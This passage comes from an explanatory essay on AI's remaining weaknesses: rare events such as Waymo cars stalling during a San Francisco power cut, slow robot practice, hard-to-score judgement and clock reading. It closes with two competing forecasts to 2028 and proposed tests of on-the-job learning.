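Marcus had told Musk that the main difficulty would be rare events, because there is little data on them. He guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car able to drive anywhere without human help in 2022 or 2023, and he was right. A power cut in December 2025 illustrated his point when it put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human, and so many did this at once that stopped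 cars blocked junctions. Each request was reasonable by itself, but none of the cars detected, as most human drivers would have, that the whole district had lost power and that waiting for advice was making things worse.

### What the failures have in common

As the mathematical results suggested, AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer and practice is fast. Physical practice is far slower. A robot that takes two minutes to try loading a dishwasher can make 720 attempts a day, if someone puts the dishes back each time. If checking a small proof takes five seconds, 10,000 processors can check about 170 million a day. Robots can also practice quickly in simulated kitchens, but the gap between 90% and 12% suggests how much the simulations leave out.

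Judgement is hard to train because the attempts are hard to score. No program can tell whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking, so developers have to pay people to decide or let another model do it. Using a model is cheaper, but Epoch found that models prefer their own output to better human work, and a model that can't recognise better work would reward the wrong attempts. Learning on the job is even harder to train, because the evidence that a decision was wrong may arrive months later.

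Reading clocks doesn't fit this pattern. A program can draw a million clock faces and label each with the correct time, so training examples are easy to produce. Models probably did badly because hardly any developers had trained them on the task. That suggests the failure can be fixed, but also that skill at geometry and physics didn't spread to a task that children learn at primary school.

### What the next two years could show

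On one reading, the gaps will close as developers widen the training. AI improved quickly at clocks and computer use, and Fable 5.2's average at Epoch was well above Fable 5.1's from a few weeks earlier, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. There are early signs in robotics too. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot in about 100 homes and found that it did nearly as well in a new home as one trained on data from that home. If this reading is right, by the end of 2028 AI should meet Epoch's standard on most of the present tasks, invent training methods as good as those in ordinary papers, and cook simple meals in kitchens it has never seen. It should also do well on new tasks that no developer had thought to train for.

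The other reading is that AI still lacks something, perhaps the ability to keep learning or to notice when a result makes no sense. If so, scores on existing tests would still rise, since developers can train for those. But AI would score low on each new kind of work until it was trained for that work, robots would do well mainly in kitchens like the ones they trained in, and companies would keep paying people to catch mistakes like Astra's token limit.

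Low first scores alone aren't enough to decide between the two, because hardly anyone publishes a test that current models already pass. Epoch could avoid this problem by choosing new tasks from its work at random, before trying any model on them, and keeping the ones that AI passes. An employer could run a different test by giving a model the same job for six months, letting it keep notes, and comparing its sixth month with its first. A person would normally be much better by then. If the model improved about as much on problems its notes didn't cover, it would be hard to argue that it can't learn on the job.
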